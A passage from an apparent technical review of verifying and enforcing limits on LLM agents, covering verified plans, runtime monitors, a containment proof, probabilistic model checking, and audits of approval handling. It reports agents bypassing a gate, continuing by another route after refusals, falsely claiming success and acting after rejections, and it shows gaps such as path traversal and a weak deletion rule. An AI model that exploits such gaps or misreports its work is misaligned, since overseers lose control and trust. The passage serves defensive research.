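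The second assumption also requires the gate to handle proposals and events one at a time, even when several agents are working, and to record an event only after it has happened. It requires an admitted action to take effect together with its transition, with no outside event in between.

### Unmatched events and unobserved events

A sandbox cannot ensure that outside events reach the gate. Some reach it automatically, such as the response to a tool call the gate made, or a human decision that takes effect only through the gate. Other events, such as an incident or the completion of a rollout, have to come from their source over an authenticated channel.

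If the gate observes an event that matches no enabled uncontrollable transition, it stops admitting actions and escalates to a human, because the marking may no longer describe the system. For example, a report that a rollout has completed has no matching transition if the gate never admitted a rollout, so the halt could reveal that the agent had already bypassed the gate. The gate stops admitting actions even if the human never receives the alert. A rollout already under way continues, but in the version with a publish step it ends up staged and does not go live.

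The gate cannot respond to an event it does not observe. If an incident freezes releases and no report arrives, the marking still shows "no freeze", and the gate allows publication without halting or escalating. Its logic works correctly but uses an out-of-date record, as happened at Wenzhou.

A late report doesn't trigger a halt either. Suppose the incident happens, the agent then publishes, and the report arrives last. The incident still matches an enabled transition, so the net records a release followed by a freeze, which is a permitted order, and the marking doesn't show that the forbidden event has happened.

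Gu and Zhu therefore require the gate to register every such event before it allows the next action. They suggest that it query the source of freezes before each release. By the fail-safe principle, it should refuse the release if it gets no response. Even then, an incident could occur between the response and the publication, the same kind of gap as in Remote Agent's daemon. The deployment service could close this gap only by checking for a freeze and publishing in a single operation that no incident can interrupt.

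## Agent plans and frameworks verified with theorem provers

An engineer has to draw Gu and Zhu's release net before the agent starts, which suits a job that follows the same steps every time. A customer-service agent gets a different request in each conversation, so *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new plan for each one. Dafny, the verifier used in the Italian railway project, checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

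Soteria uses two kinds of rule. A tool contract covers a single call, with a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy rule covers the order of calls and the data that pass between them. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. A language model drafts both kinds of rule from the company's documents, and people correct the drafts.

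### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the agent has completed the request, or in a halting state, where it cannot safely continue. He and colleagues give this faulty plan for cancelling a reservation:

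| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| look up | fetch the reservation | check age |
| check age | compute the hours since booking | check rules |
| check rules | none | cancel if 24 hours or fewer, otherwise not permitted |
| cancel | cancel the reservation | done |
| done | none | accepting end |
| not permitted | none | halting end |

The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown. To detect this, Soteria gives the Dafny model a numbered log for each tool that a rule mentions. At each end state, Dafny must prove that every logged cancellation came after a check that returned "not flown" for the same reservation.

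The rule holds on the path to "not permitted", where the agent cancels nothing, but the proof fails on the path to "done", where the agent makes one cancellation without checking the flown status. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the error to the language model, which can retry up to eight times. The repaired plan needs both the missing call and a guard that leads to "not permitted" if the customer has flown.

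Soteria gives each state a formula, Σ, that describes everything that could be true there. It builds Σ from the guards passed and the postconditions of earlier tool calls. Before each tool call, Dafny proves that Σ and the guard together imply the tool's precondition. The proof doesn't require real reservations. It covers every result that the contracts allow, but not results that break a contract.

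Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no version of a plan passes, the agent proceeds with the one that came closest to passing.

### Progress and endless loops

He and colleagues also check that a plan cannot get stuck. For every state that is not an end, Dafny proves two things:

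- **Reachability:** Σ is satisfiable, so the state is not part of a dead branch.
- **Guard feasibility:** Σ ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so at least one guard is always true.

In "check rules", the two guards cover every possible age of a booking. If the plan had only the guard for 24 hours or fewer, a booking made last week would leave the agent without a next step.

This check does not rule out endless loops. Suppose a plan looks up a flight's status and, if the answer is "unknown", looks it up again. Every state is reachable and some guard is always true, so the plan passes even if the answer stays "unknown" forever. A check for deadlocks would miss the payment agent's endless retries for the same reason.

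Soteria separately rejects any plan whose graph contains a cycle, which rules out the loop. A run therefore visits each state at most once, so the six-state cancellation plan ends after at most five transitions if every tool call returns. This "will" property holds whatever the language model chooses.

However, it is a property of the plan, not of the agent's actual run. After a network timeout, the model receives the error and may try again. In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the model may also make calls outside the plan. They limited each task in their experiments to 100 steps.

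An end state also does not have to involve a person. In one of the published examples, a plan that cannot cancel a reservation halts in a state named `escalate`. The plan makes no tool call there, so it sends no alert.

### Follow-up actions when a run halts early

Most of Soteria's rules forbid a call until something else has happened. Only two of the 98 rules in the evaluation require a later action, which is that the agent read a file back after writing or editing it. Such a requirement is normally a liveness property, but an acyclic plan has a last step, so Dafny can check at the end whether the read took place. Agentproof, by contrast, lets a workflow exit while a review is still pending in its automaton.

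He and colleagues say in their main text that Soteria verifies follow-up actions on every accepting path, but in their appendix they also include halting states. Under the narrower description in the main text, a plan that writes a file, finds a problem and halts would pass this check even though nobody has read the file back.

Neither version covers a run that stops outside the plan. At runtime, a monitor checks for missing follow-ups only when the task is complete. If a tool breaks its contract just after the agent has written a file, Soteria aborts the run before the follow-up read. This prevents further tool calls but leaves the file unchecked.

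### What the monitor adds

The monitor is necessary because some plans fail part of the verification and the agent may not follow its plan. Before each tool call, the monitor checks the call's precondition and adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones. If the extended record breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the call. The agent then sees the reason and the remaining steps of the plan, which can help it find another way.

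After each call, the monitor compares the result with the postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run because the proofs about the plan relied on that postcondition. The abort cannot undo what the tool has already done, and the published abort rules do not include alerting a human. If the tool reports a cancellation that never took place, the monitor does not detect the error.

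He and colleagues measured what each part contributes by adding them one at a time on 50 airline tasks. A success is a completed task with no rule violations:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks without violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks without violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
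| With the monitor as well | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

The monitor eliminated the violations, while the theorem prover alone made little difference. Soteria has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call outside them. In that mode the proof would apply to the agent's actions, but the agent could not look up a second reservation if the customer asked about it.

### Results on 207 tasks

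The full evaluation used four language models and three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which tests long jobs with files and other tools. He and colleagues compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails, a language-model judge and two rule-based monitors. Soteria had no violations in any task. The best result for any alternative on any benchmark was 93 per cent of tasks without violations. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's:

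| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The agents were almost certain to show no violations, because the researchers scored them by the same rules that the monitor enforces. The researchers also corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

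The success rates are more informative, but most come from a single run. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and the best alternative 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Success rates on Toolathlon were low throughout. Even Opus completed only eight of 43 tasks with Soteria, compared with five without it.

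The results also don't show whether the agent would hand a task to a human when it should. None of the 98 rules requires it to do so, and four restrict when it may. On the retail tasks, Opus without guardrails transferred 23 customers to human staff, which the benchmark counted as a failure if the task required the agent to act. In one case, the agent transferred the customer although it had already found everything it needed for an exchange. With Soteria's plan, it correctly completed the exchange.

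### Verifying the framework instead of the plan

Dafny checks Soteria's plans but not the monitor that enforces the rules. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply Dafny to the software between the model and its tools. They verified the part of PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, that carries out the model's requests. Those requests arrive as four kinds of typed action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

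The theorem concerns single steps. In state s, the framework receives action a, produces event e (such as reading a file) and moves to state s′. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is allowed. Dafny proves two premises:

1. In an abstract model of the framework, every step satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. A detailed model refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states, and for each step of the detailed model the abstract model has a matching step with the same action. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, so does the detailed step.

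It follows by induction that every step of the detailed model satisfies the policy.

Dafny represents the language model as a procedure with no body, so the proof must hold for any action the model proposes at any moment. For example, if the agent requests a payroll file outside the workspace, the framework produces an event with no effect. The same limits would apply to a more capable model, provided that it can only affect things through typed actions.

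That proviso is complete mediation, and the proof takes it for granted along with several other things:

- The policy expresses what its designers intended.
- The mapping between the two models' states and events is right.
- The parser and connecting code turn the model's output into typed actions correctly.
- Dafny's verifier works, and so does its compiler, which translates the verified code into Python.

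The policy is the easiest of these to get wrong. The published theorem checks whether a file's path starts with the workspace path. If the workspace is `/work`, the path `/work/../payroll.csv` passes this check but points outside the folder, so other code would have to simplify paths first. The choice of actions also matters, because if one approved tool can run any command, the theorem remains true but guarantees very little.

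A framework that rejected every action would also satisfy the theorem. The step limit prevents the agent from running indefinitely, but the policy does not require the agent to tell anyone that it has stopped.

Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal models and proofs, so they added three automatic checks for empty or overly weak specifications. In one test, the agent retrieved documents, but the specification template had no field for them, and the language model left the list of tool calls empty. The condition "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no calls to check, as with the missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast. The specification passed all three checks. Moon and Varshney report this failure and propose a further check that each condition has something to apply to.

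### Translating rules into formulas

Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck for verifying agents. The low success rates they cite come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark with three simple domains such as stacking blocks. GPT-4o's translations looked valid in 94.4 per cent of cases, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. According to the review, the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent.

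The error rate depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six newer models on goals written by video-game testers. Each model translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly into PDDL, although translating a goal is a narrower task than describing a whole planning problem.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the Planetarium figures as very low, the lowest of four levels, so further studies would probably find substantially different numbers. Seven of their nine main claims have this rating, and the other two are rated moderate. A single reviewer selected the studies for their review, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that reviewer had missed.

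In Soteria, a wrong rule is more dangerous than a wrong plan. Dafny and the monitor can catch a plan that breaks the rules, but only human review can catch a rule that doesn't express the policy. He and colleagues needed just a few hours per benchmark to write and check the rules, and at least two of the published formulas still differ from their descriptions:

- The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in both cases, so three passengers on a delayed flight could receive $300 instead of $150.
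- A Toolathlon rule is meant to stop the agent from deleting important files by command. The formula blocks any command that contains the letters "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". It would block `python transform.py sales.csv` because "transform" contains "rm", but allow `find . -name "*.csv" -delete`, which deletes every CSV file it finds.

### What blocking costs

The review's other main objection is that agents rarely finished a task safely and correctly, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked. This finding comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small language models on airline and retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues also rate the finding's certainty as very low.

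The paper summarises this result as "Enforcement reduces SSR", the share of tasks completed safely, but the original figures don't support that. Agents safely completed between 0 and 2.6 per cent of tasks without a verifier, and between 0 and 4.7 per cent with a verifier that knew the policy. Safe completion was already rare without blocking, and blocking did little to improve it.

The 94 per cent is also a best case, from one model on the retail tasks, and it counts proposals, not tasks. The same language model served as both agent and verifier. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page about the test set, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, because planning and verification together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many text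 tokens.

Soteria's results show that an agent can do much better under enforcement. With Soteria, agents succeeded in 60 to 88 per cent of the airline tasks and 35 to 90 per cent of the retail tasks. The same models succeeded in 20 to 52 per cent of these tasks without guardrails, so verified plans explain only part of these success rates.

He and colleagues' comparisons are better evidence that blocking can reduce task success. On the retail tasks, Opus succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time without guardrails, but only 29.8 to 38.6 per cent with the three alternatives that block actions without offering a plan. But on the airline tasks, the same three methods raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 34 per cent to between 40 and 50. Soteria also reduced success on Toolathlon, where Opus completed 30.2 per cent of tasks without guardrails if violations are ignored, compared with 18.6 per cent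 under Soteria.

The two studies also count different violations. In one of Sah and colleagues' examples, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent guessed "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the guess, but the researchers counted it as a violation. Soteria's retail rules would allow the same guess, because they require the agent to look up a customer before changing an order but do not require the name to come from the customer. Sah and colleagues also count irreversible transactions that the customer has not explicitly confirmed. Soteria's rules cover only tool calls, so they cannot check whether the customer agreed.

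## Model checking with the language model's own choices in the model

Moon and Varshney's proof and the safety proof for the release agent's gate both hold whatever the language model requests. An operator can't learn from either proof how often an agent will escalate, because both allow the language model to behave in any way. Probabilistic model checking represents that behaviour as probabilities in the model and computes how likely a bad or protective outcome is, so the result depends entirely on those probabilities.

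### From choices to a Markov chain

Suppose the payment agent has a fault that retrying cannot fix, and at each step it can send the alert, retry, or do something unsafe, such as pay the money into a different account. A Markov decision process can model this situation. It lists the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the states that may follow, but it does not specify which action the agent takes.

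A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Fixing the policy removes the open choices and turns the process into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. In an invented example, the agent escalates with probability 0.20 at each step, acts unsafely with probability 0.01 and otherwise retries.

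PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with a limit on the probability:

`P≥0.9 (¬unsafe U escalated)`

U stands for "until". The formula requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the agent escalates without first acting unsafely. Call this probability p. The agent either escalates now or retries and is back where it started, so

p = 0.20 + 0.79p, and therefore p = 0.20/0.21, or about 95 per cent.

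If the unsafe probability rises to 0.05, p falls to 0.20/0.25, or 80 per cent, and the formula no longer holds. "Escalated" here means only that the agent has sent the alert.

In this chain, endless retrying has probability zero, so the fixed probabilities replace a fairness assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also uses them to calculate the probability of escalating within d steps as p(1 − 0.79ᵈ), which is 48 per cent for three steps and 86 per cent for ten.

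### One question for each reachable state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present a tool that builds such a chain from a language model's own answers. One of their three tasks is Frozen Lake, a grid of 4 × 4 icy squares with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The tool works as follows:

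1. It turns the current state into a prompt that explains the task, gives the agent's position and asks for one action.
2. It records the language model's answer and converts it into an action. If the answer names no valid action, the tool can substitute a default.
3. It looks up where that action can lead. From the starting corner, "right" leads to the next square, to the square below, or nowhere if the agent slips against the edge.
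4. It repeats this for every new state until it finds no more.
5. It passes the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability in the formula.

The tool queries only states that the language model's choices can lead to. This saves a lot of time, because each query requires a full answer from the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, still needed over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

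In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader must not go bankrupt. Gross and colleagues tested five small language models and compared them with networks trained for each task by trial and error. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after five hours |
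| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models mostly did worse than the trained network, but Mistral's score of zero on the ice task looks better than the network's 0.18. Mistral's chain has only four states, too few to include any route to the goal. That size is consistent with a policy that always answers "up", which makes the agent slide along the top row forever. This policy meets the safety requirement but is useless because the agent never reaches the goal.

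DeepSeek's result of zero in the taxi task also partly reflects the default action, because two of its answers named no valid action. The tool verifies the language model together with the prompt template and the program that interprets the answers.

### Newer models and a better question

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) instead computes the probability of reaching the goal. Here a newer language model, either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K3.1-Pro, reads a formal description of the task and writes all the weights of a small neural network, which then chooses the actions. In all 18 runs across Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a stock-market task, the network achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. On Frozen Lake this is 0.822, so the trained network's 0.18 chance of falling in was close to the unavoidable risk of trying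 to cross.

The improvement is large, but better language models explain only part of it. The newer models received the complete rules and the property to satisfy, while the small models received a short prompt. The newer models may also have seen the tasks in training, since the tasks are public.

Gross also tested a stricter requirement, that the taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that meets it with probability 1. In one of them, the language model revised a network using a list of optimal actions. The share of states in which the network chose an optimal action rose from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. Storm detected this, and one round of feedback restored the property. An accuracy score would not have revealed the failure, because a few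 wrong choices on the taxi's route affect the result more than thousands of choices elsewhere.

### Why identical prompts must give identical answers

The 2025 tool queries the language model once for each state and treats the answer as permanent, but a run may return to the same state many times. Suppose the language model gives a fatal answer once in 100 times, and a run passes through that state 50 times. The chance of at least one fatal answer is about 39 per cent. If the tool recorded the usual answer, that chance is zero in the chain.

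Gross and colleagues therefore ran the language models on their own computer with fixed random seeds. On a shared server, outputs may vary even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large study in which outputs still differed under these settings. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a common cause. Servers process several users' prompts together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change a close choice between two tokens. Software can prevent this, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent.

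Another solution would be to add the probability of each possible answer to the chain, but the software that ran the language models did not give Gross and colleagues access to these probabilities. A conversation history would be a bigger obstacle, because each history gives a different prompt and would therefore need its own state.

### AgentGuard and its successor

Most agents work in settings for which nobody has written a Markov decision process. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning one from the agent while it runs. The developer defines the states and actions, and the software records a transition after every tool call. If running the tests has led to "tests passed" in 30 of 40 cases, the software estimates the probability of that transition as 0.75. The model checker Storm regularly rechecks the updated model, and AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic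 response when a result crosses a set limit.

Koohestani built a working prototype and connected it to RepairAgent, which uses a language model to fix software bugs. The paper reports no test of whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened or whether the alerts prevented any failures. It leaves automatic definition of states, faster rechecking and support for several interacting agents to future work.

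In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) automate the definition of states with software that groups recorded situations by the tool the agent tends to use next. They tested it on a simple file-handling agent with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected both main kinds of anomaly but raised many false alarms for one of them. They have not yet built the step that should correct this by splitting states that are too broad.

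Both tools also compute the highest possible probability of success, and the second also computes the lowest possible probability of failure. These are best cases over all the choices the agent could make. For the payment agent, the highest probability of escalating is 1, because it could always choose to send the alert, even if it never does in practice. An operator who wants a guarantee needs the lowest probability of escalating, or a chain that includes the agent's actual choices.

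### Stronger evidence from a household agent

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, learn a chain of this second kind. In the version for an October 2026 conference, they test it on simulated household tasks with an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini. Yes-or-no facts define the states, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Before deployment, the software learns the transition probabilities from recorded runs. During a task, it looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, and it intervenes if this falls below a threshold:

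| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

These results are good evidence that a learned chain can identify risky situations early enough to help, but weaker evidence that its probabilities are correct. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task but calculated that they would need between 530 and 100,000 to be 95 per cent confident of an error below ten percentage points. Each task had its own chain, so there would be no chain for an unfamiliar request. Stopping is also not always a protective state, since a stove that is on when the agent stops will stay on. Wang and colleagues suggest alerting a person as another option but did not test it.

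They also tested the method on a driving simulator whose control software contains no language model. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at a threshold that also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

### How far to trust the 95 per cent

The payment agent's operator would have to estimate the per-step probabilities of escalation (0.20) and of an unsafe action (0.01) from logs. One unsafe action in 100 steps gives an estimate of 0.01, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.0003 to 0.054. At the upper end, the agent escalates before taking an unsafe action in only 79 per cent of cases.

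Suppose the log contains 20 escalations, 80 retries and no unsafe action. Koohestani and colleagues treat unobserved transitions as impossible, which would make eventual escalation certain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every count, which gives eventual escalation a probability of 21/22, or about 95 per cent. The results differ only because the two methods treat unobserved transitions differently.

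The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way on its fourth attempt as on its first. A language model that can see its earlier attempts may start to repeat them. If it always retries after three failures, about 49 per cent of runs never end and only 48 per cent reach escalation. Adding a retry counter to the state would represent this, but would divide the same log among more states, leaving less data for each. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a test for memory that checks whether also knowing the previous state improves the prediction of the next one. Combined with a check on the time to success, the test rejected all 15 artificial sets of runs with such memory and accepted all 30 without it. Nobody has applied it to step-by-step logs from real agents.

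Conditions can change after the operator has collected the log. Suppose the log has 10 unsafe actions in 1,000 steps, and an update to the language model then raises the unsafe probability to 0.05. After another 100 steps, the combined log has about 15 unsafe actions in 1,100 steps. The estimate is still 94 per cent, although the true figure is 80 per cent. AgentGuard's counts would lag in this way unless it gave old data less weight. The chain that Wang and colleagues use does not change during operation.

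An attacker can do more damage because they choose the input instead of leaving it to chance. If an injected instruction raises the unsafe probability to 0.60, escalation comes first in only 25 per cent of cases, however many ordinary runs are in the log. A modeller could treat the attacker's options as choices in a Markov decision process and compute the worst case, but would first have to list the attacks and measure how the agent responds to each.

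A gate that blocks the unsafe action needs none of these estimates, because its guarantee holds for every sequence of proposals. The attacker could still prevent escalation by making the agent retry every time.

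## An audit of approval and rejection in agent software

Many of the designs described so far rely on a person to approve or reject risky actions, which protects people only if the software obeys the decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by examining the language model that proposes actions, the framework that runs them, and the workflow that connects the steps.

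### Two obligations

A reviewer's decision authorises some actions, denies some effects and may set conditions, such as a minimum bank balance. A later decision replaces an earlier one. Deng and colleagues derive two obligations from this:

- **Refusal safety:** no effect occurs while a denial of it is in force, or `G (denied → ¬effect)`. Reversing the effect afterwards doesn't cure the violation.
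- **Bounded authorization completeness:** the system completes every eligible action within a horizon of H turns, or `a ∈ done(τ, H) for every eligible action a`. Here done(τ, H) is the set of actions completed in the first H turns of run τ. An action is eligible if its authorisation still stands, its conditions hold and the system is able to carry it out.

The horizon makes the second obligation a safety property too, but a monitor that can only block actions can enforce just the first.

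The researchers ran each case twice from the same state, once with an approval and once with a rejection. A dummy agent that did nothing prevented all 100 denied effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks. A second dummy agent that executed every action completed all the approved tasks but also caused every denied effect. The researchers scored runs by the changes in the business records, without using a language model as judge. If an approved action had not been carried out, they executed it on a copy of the data to confirm that it was possible.

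### Seven unfinished approvals

The tests of language models used an online shop's customer service, with tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address:

| Model | Approved tasks completed | 95% interval | Denied effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 90.2–98.4% | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 96.3–100% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 91.5–99.0% | 0 of 100 |

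Even with zero denied effects in 100 runs, the true rate for each model could be as high as 3.7 per cent. The researchers also chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the figures don't show how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

In most of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked for confirmation again or reopened a decision. One agent cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked about the second. Another confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. Asking again can be right, as when an agent discovered a price difference that the customer hadn't agreed to. The audit still counts such a task as unfinished.

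Of a further 3,300 approvals, 68 (about 2 per cent) left the task unfinished. Restating exactly which action the reviewer had approved made three more tasks reliable for GPT-6.1-Sol. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it made two tasks reliable but three others unreliable, so it is not yet a general remedy.

### Approvals lost by the framework

Deng and colleagues then held the model's proposals, the decisions and the business data fixed, so any loss had to come from the framework.

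CrewAI 1.15.37 lost approvals when a workflow paused at a router or at a point where parallel branches join. It saved the approval but did not reschedule the approved step. It omitted 336 of 672 approved effects, while all 672 rejections worked. After the researchers repaired a copy of the scheduling code, all 672 approvals went through. The runs reused 42 proposals from 20 customers. The loss of exactly half the approved effects suggests a fault that always occurs in certain configurations, rather than a 50 per cent chance of losing any given approval.

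Google's Agent Development Kit 2.14.0 lost approvals that arrived together. In each of three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations. When the reviewer's two approvals came in one reply, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. It lost no approvals when they came separately. In similar replays, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK completed the approved work, so the loss is avoidable.

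When an approval is lost, the agent does less than it could, and whether that is harmless depends on the action. In the paper's opening example, an officer approves the cancellation of two military strikes, but the agent cancels only one.

### A transfer after its condition had lapsed

Suppose an account holds $1,000, and a reviewer approves a $400 transfer provided that at least $500 remains afterwards. Before the transfer runs, another authorised payment takes $200 from the account. The transfer would now leave only $400, so it should not go ahead.

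Deng and colleagues tested this kind of case with simulated banking tools and Agno 3.1.12, another agent framework. When the balance changed after the reviewer had approved a transfer, the transfer still went through in all four runs per model. In a second test, the reviewer withdrew one transfer and approved a different one. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction, again in four runs per model.

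The second failure clearly breaks refusal safety. The first is harder to classify because nobody rejected the transfer, but its approval no longer applied. A specification should cover this case explicitly, for example with `G (transfer executes → approved ∧ condition holds)`. As with the release agent's freeze, the software must check the condition and execute the transfer in a single operation.

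The problem also occurs outside Agno. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that in 70 of 90 runs, a Qwen model working in a browser completed an action after losing its authorisation.

### Four workflows that acted after a rejection

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows from connected steps. Deng and colleagues started with 5,606 public n8n workflows, of which 221 contained both a pause and an AI-related step. They selected 100 whose approval paths looked clear enough to interpret and replayed the part after the decision in n8n 2.43.5, with outside services intercepted. In 59 workflows they could compare approval with rejection. Most of the others dropped out because the replay didn't reach an end.

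Four of the 59 (6.8 per cent, 95 per cent interval 2.7 to 16.2) carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the reviewer's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video for production, or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". Changing "Approved" to "Pending" fixed it.

All four passed a check for an approval gate, and they could also pass Agentproof's search, which ignores what the human decides. The paired replay finds such errors, but only for the data and decisions that the researchers tried.

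A specification has to deny the result a person rejected, because if it denies only one command, an agent could comply and still get the same result with a different command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still within the intended limit.

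### RECEIPT: questions that nobody answers

Approval can also go wrong inside a single command. Many programs prompt the user before acting, for example to confirm deleting a file. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an agent runs such a program and nobody answers. With the program's input closed, 18 of 156 tested commands reported success without doing what the agent had requested. With a terminal open but nobody typing, 123 of 125 waited until the researchers' time limit.

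Another danger is that a terminal left open between commands can send a queued command as the answer to a confirmation prompt. In one test, the agent had queued `cd ..` before a database script asked for confirmation. The script received `cd ..` as the answer and rebuilt the database.

Their tool, Receipt, detects that a program is waiting and reports this to the agent. One process, the sender, types the agent's input, while another, the observer, may interrupt a waiting program. The sender may deliver input only if

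`c = |E| ∧ (r = blocked ⇒ seen)`

E is the log of reports and c is the number of reports the agent has read, so the first part means that the agent has read every report. The second part means that if a program is blocked at a question, the agent has seen that question.

Yang and colleagues wrote the protocol in TLA+, a specification language designed by Lamport, and checked seven properties with the model checker TLC over 499 states. Without the protocol's rules, five of the seven failed. Five rules removed the violations, each by excluding one order of events:

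| What must not happen | Rule | Tests on real processes |
|---|---|---|
| Old input reaches the command line after an interruption | Sender and observer share a lock, and the sender defers input while a report is unread | 3 |
| The observer interrupts a program before scheduled input arrives | The observer waits while input is still scheduled | 2 |
| A report describes a program as waiting after it has exited | The observer checks the program again before interrupting it | 8 |
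| Queued input answers a question the agent hasn't seen | The sender holds the input and reports it with the question | 4 |
| A late report holds up the agent's next input | The agent's reading step waits up to 1.2 seconds for a pending report | 4 |

A second small model covers two more rules. One holds back input that doesn't fit the question, such as a command typed at a passphrase prompt, until the agent has read the reason. The other stops the observer from interrupting at a follow-up question before the agent has read the report about it.

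The tests used real programs and a real terminal, without a language model. For the first four rows, the researchers reproduced the error without the rule and then showed that the rule prevented it. This guards against a common weakness of hand-built models, where the error occurs or the repair works only in the model. One gap remains because the model treats the observer's last check and its interruption as a single step, but a real program could exit between them.

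In 225 runs, false claims of success by five language models fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with Receipt. With a persistent terminal, one model completed all 25 tasks that had a blocking question, up from 17. However, Receipt passes the question to the agent, not to a person. It ensures that the agent sees a question such as "Delete everything?" before any answer is entered, but the agent may still answer yes.

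### How well people review agents

In the audit, the reviewer's decision is correct by definition. Real reviewers make mistakes, and several recent studies measure how often.

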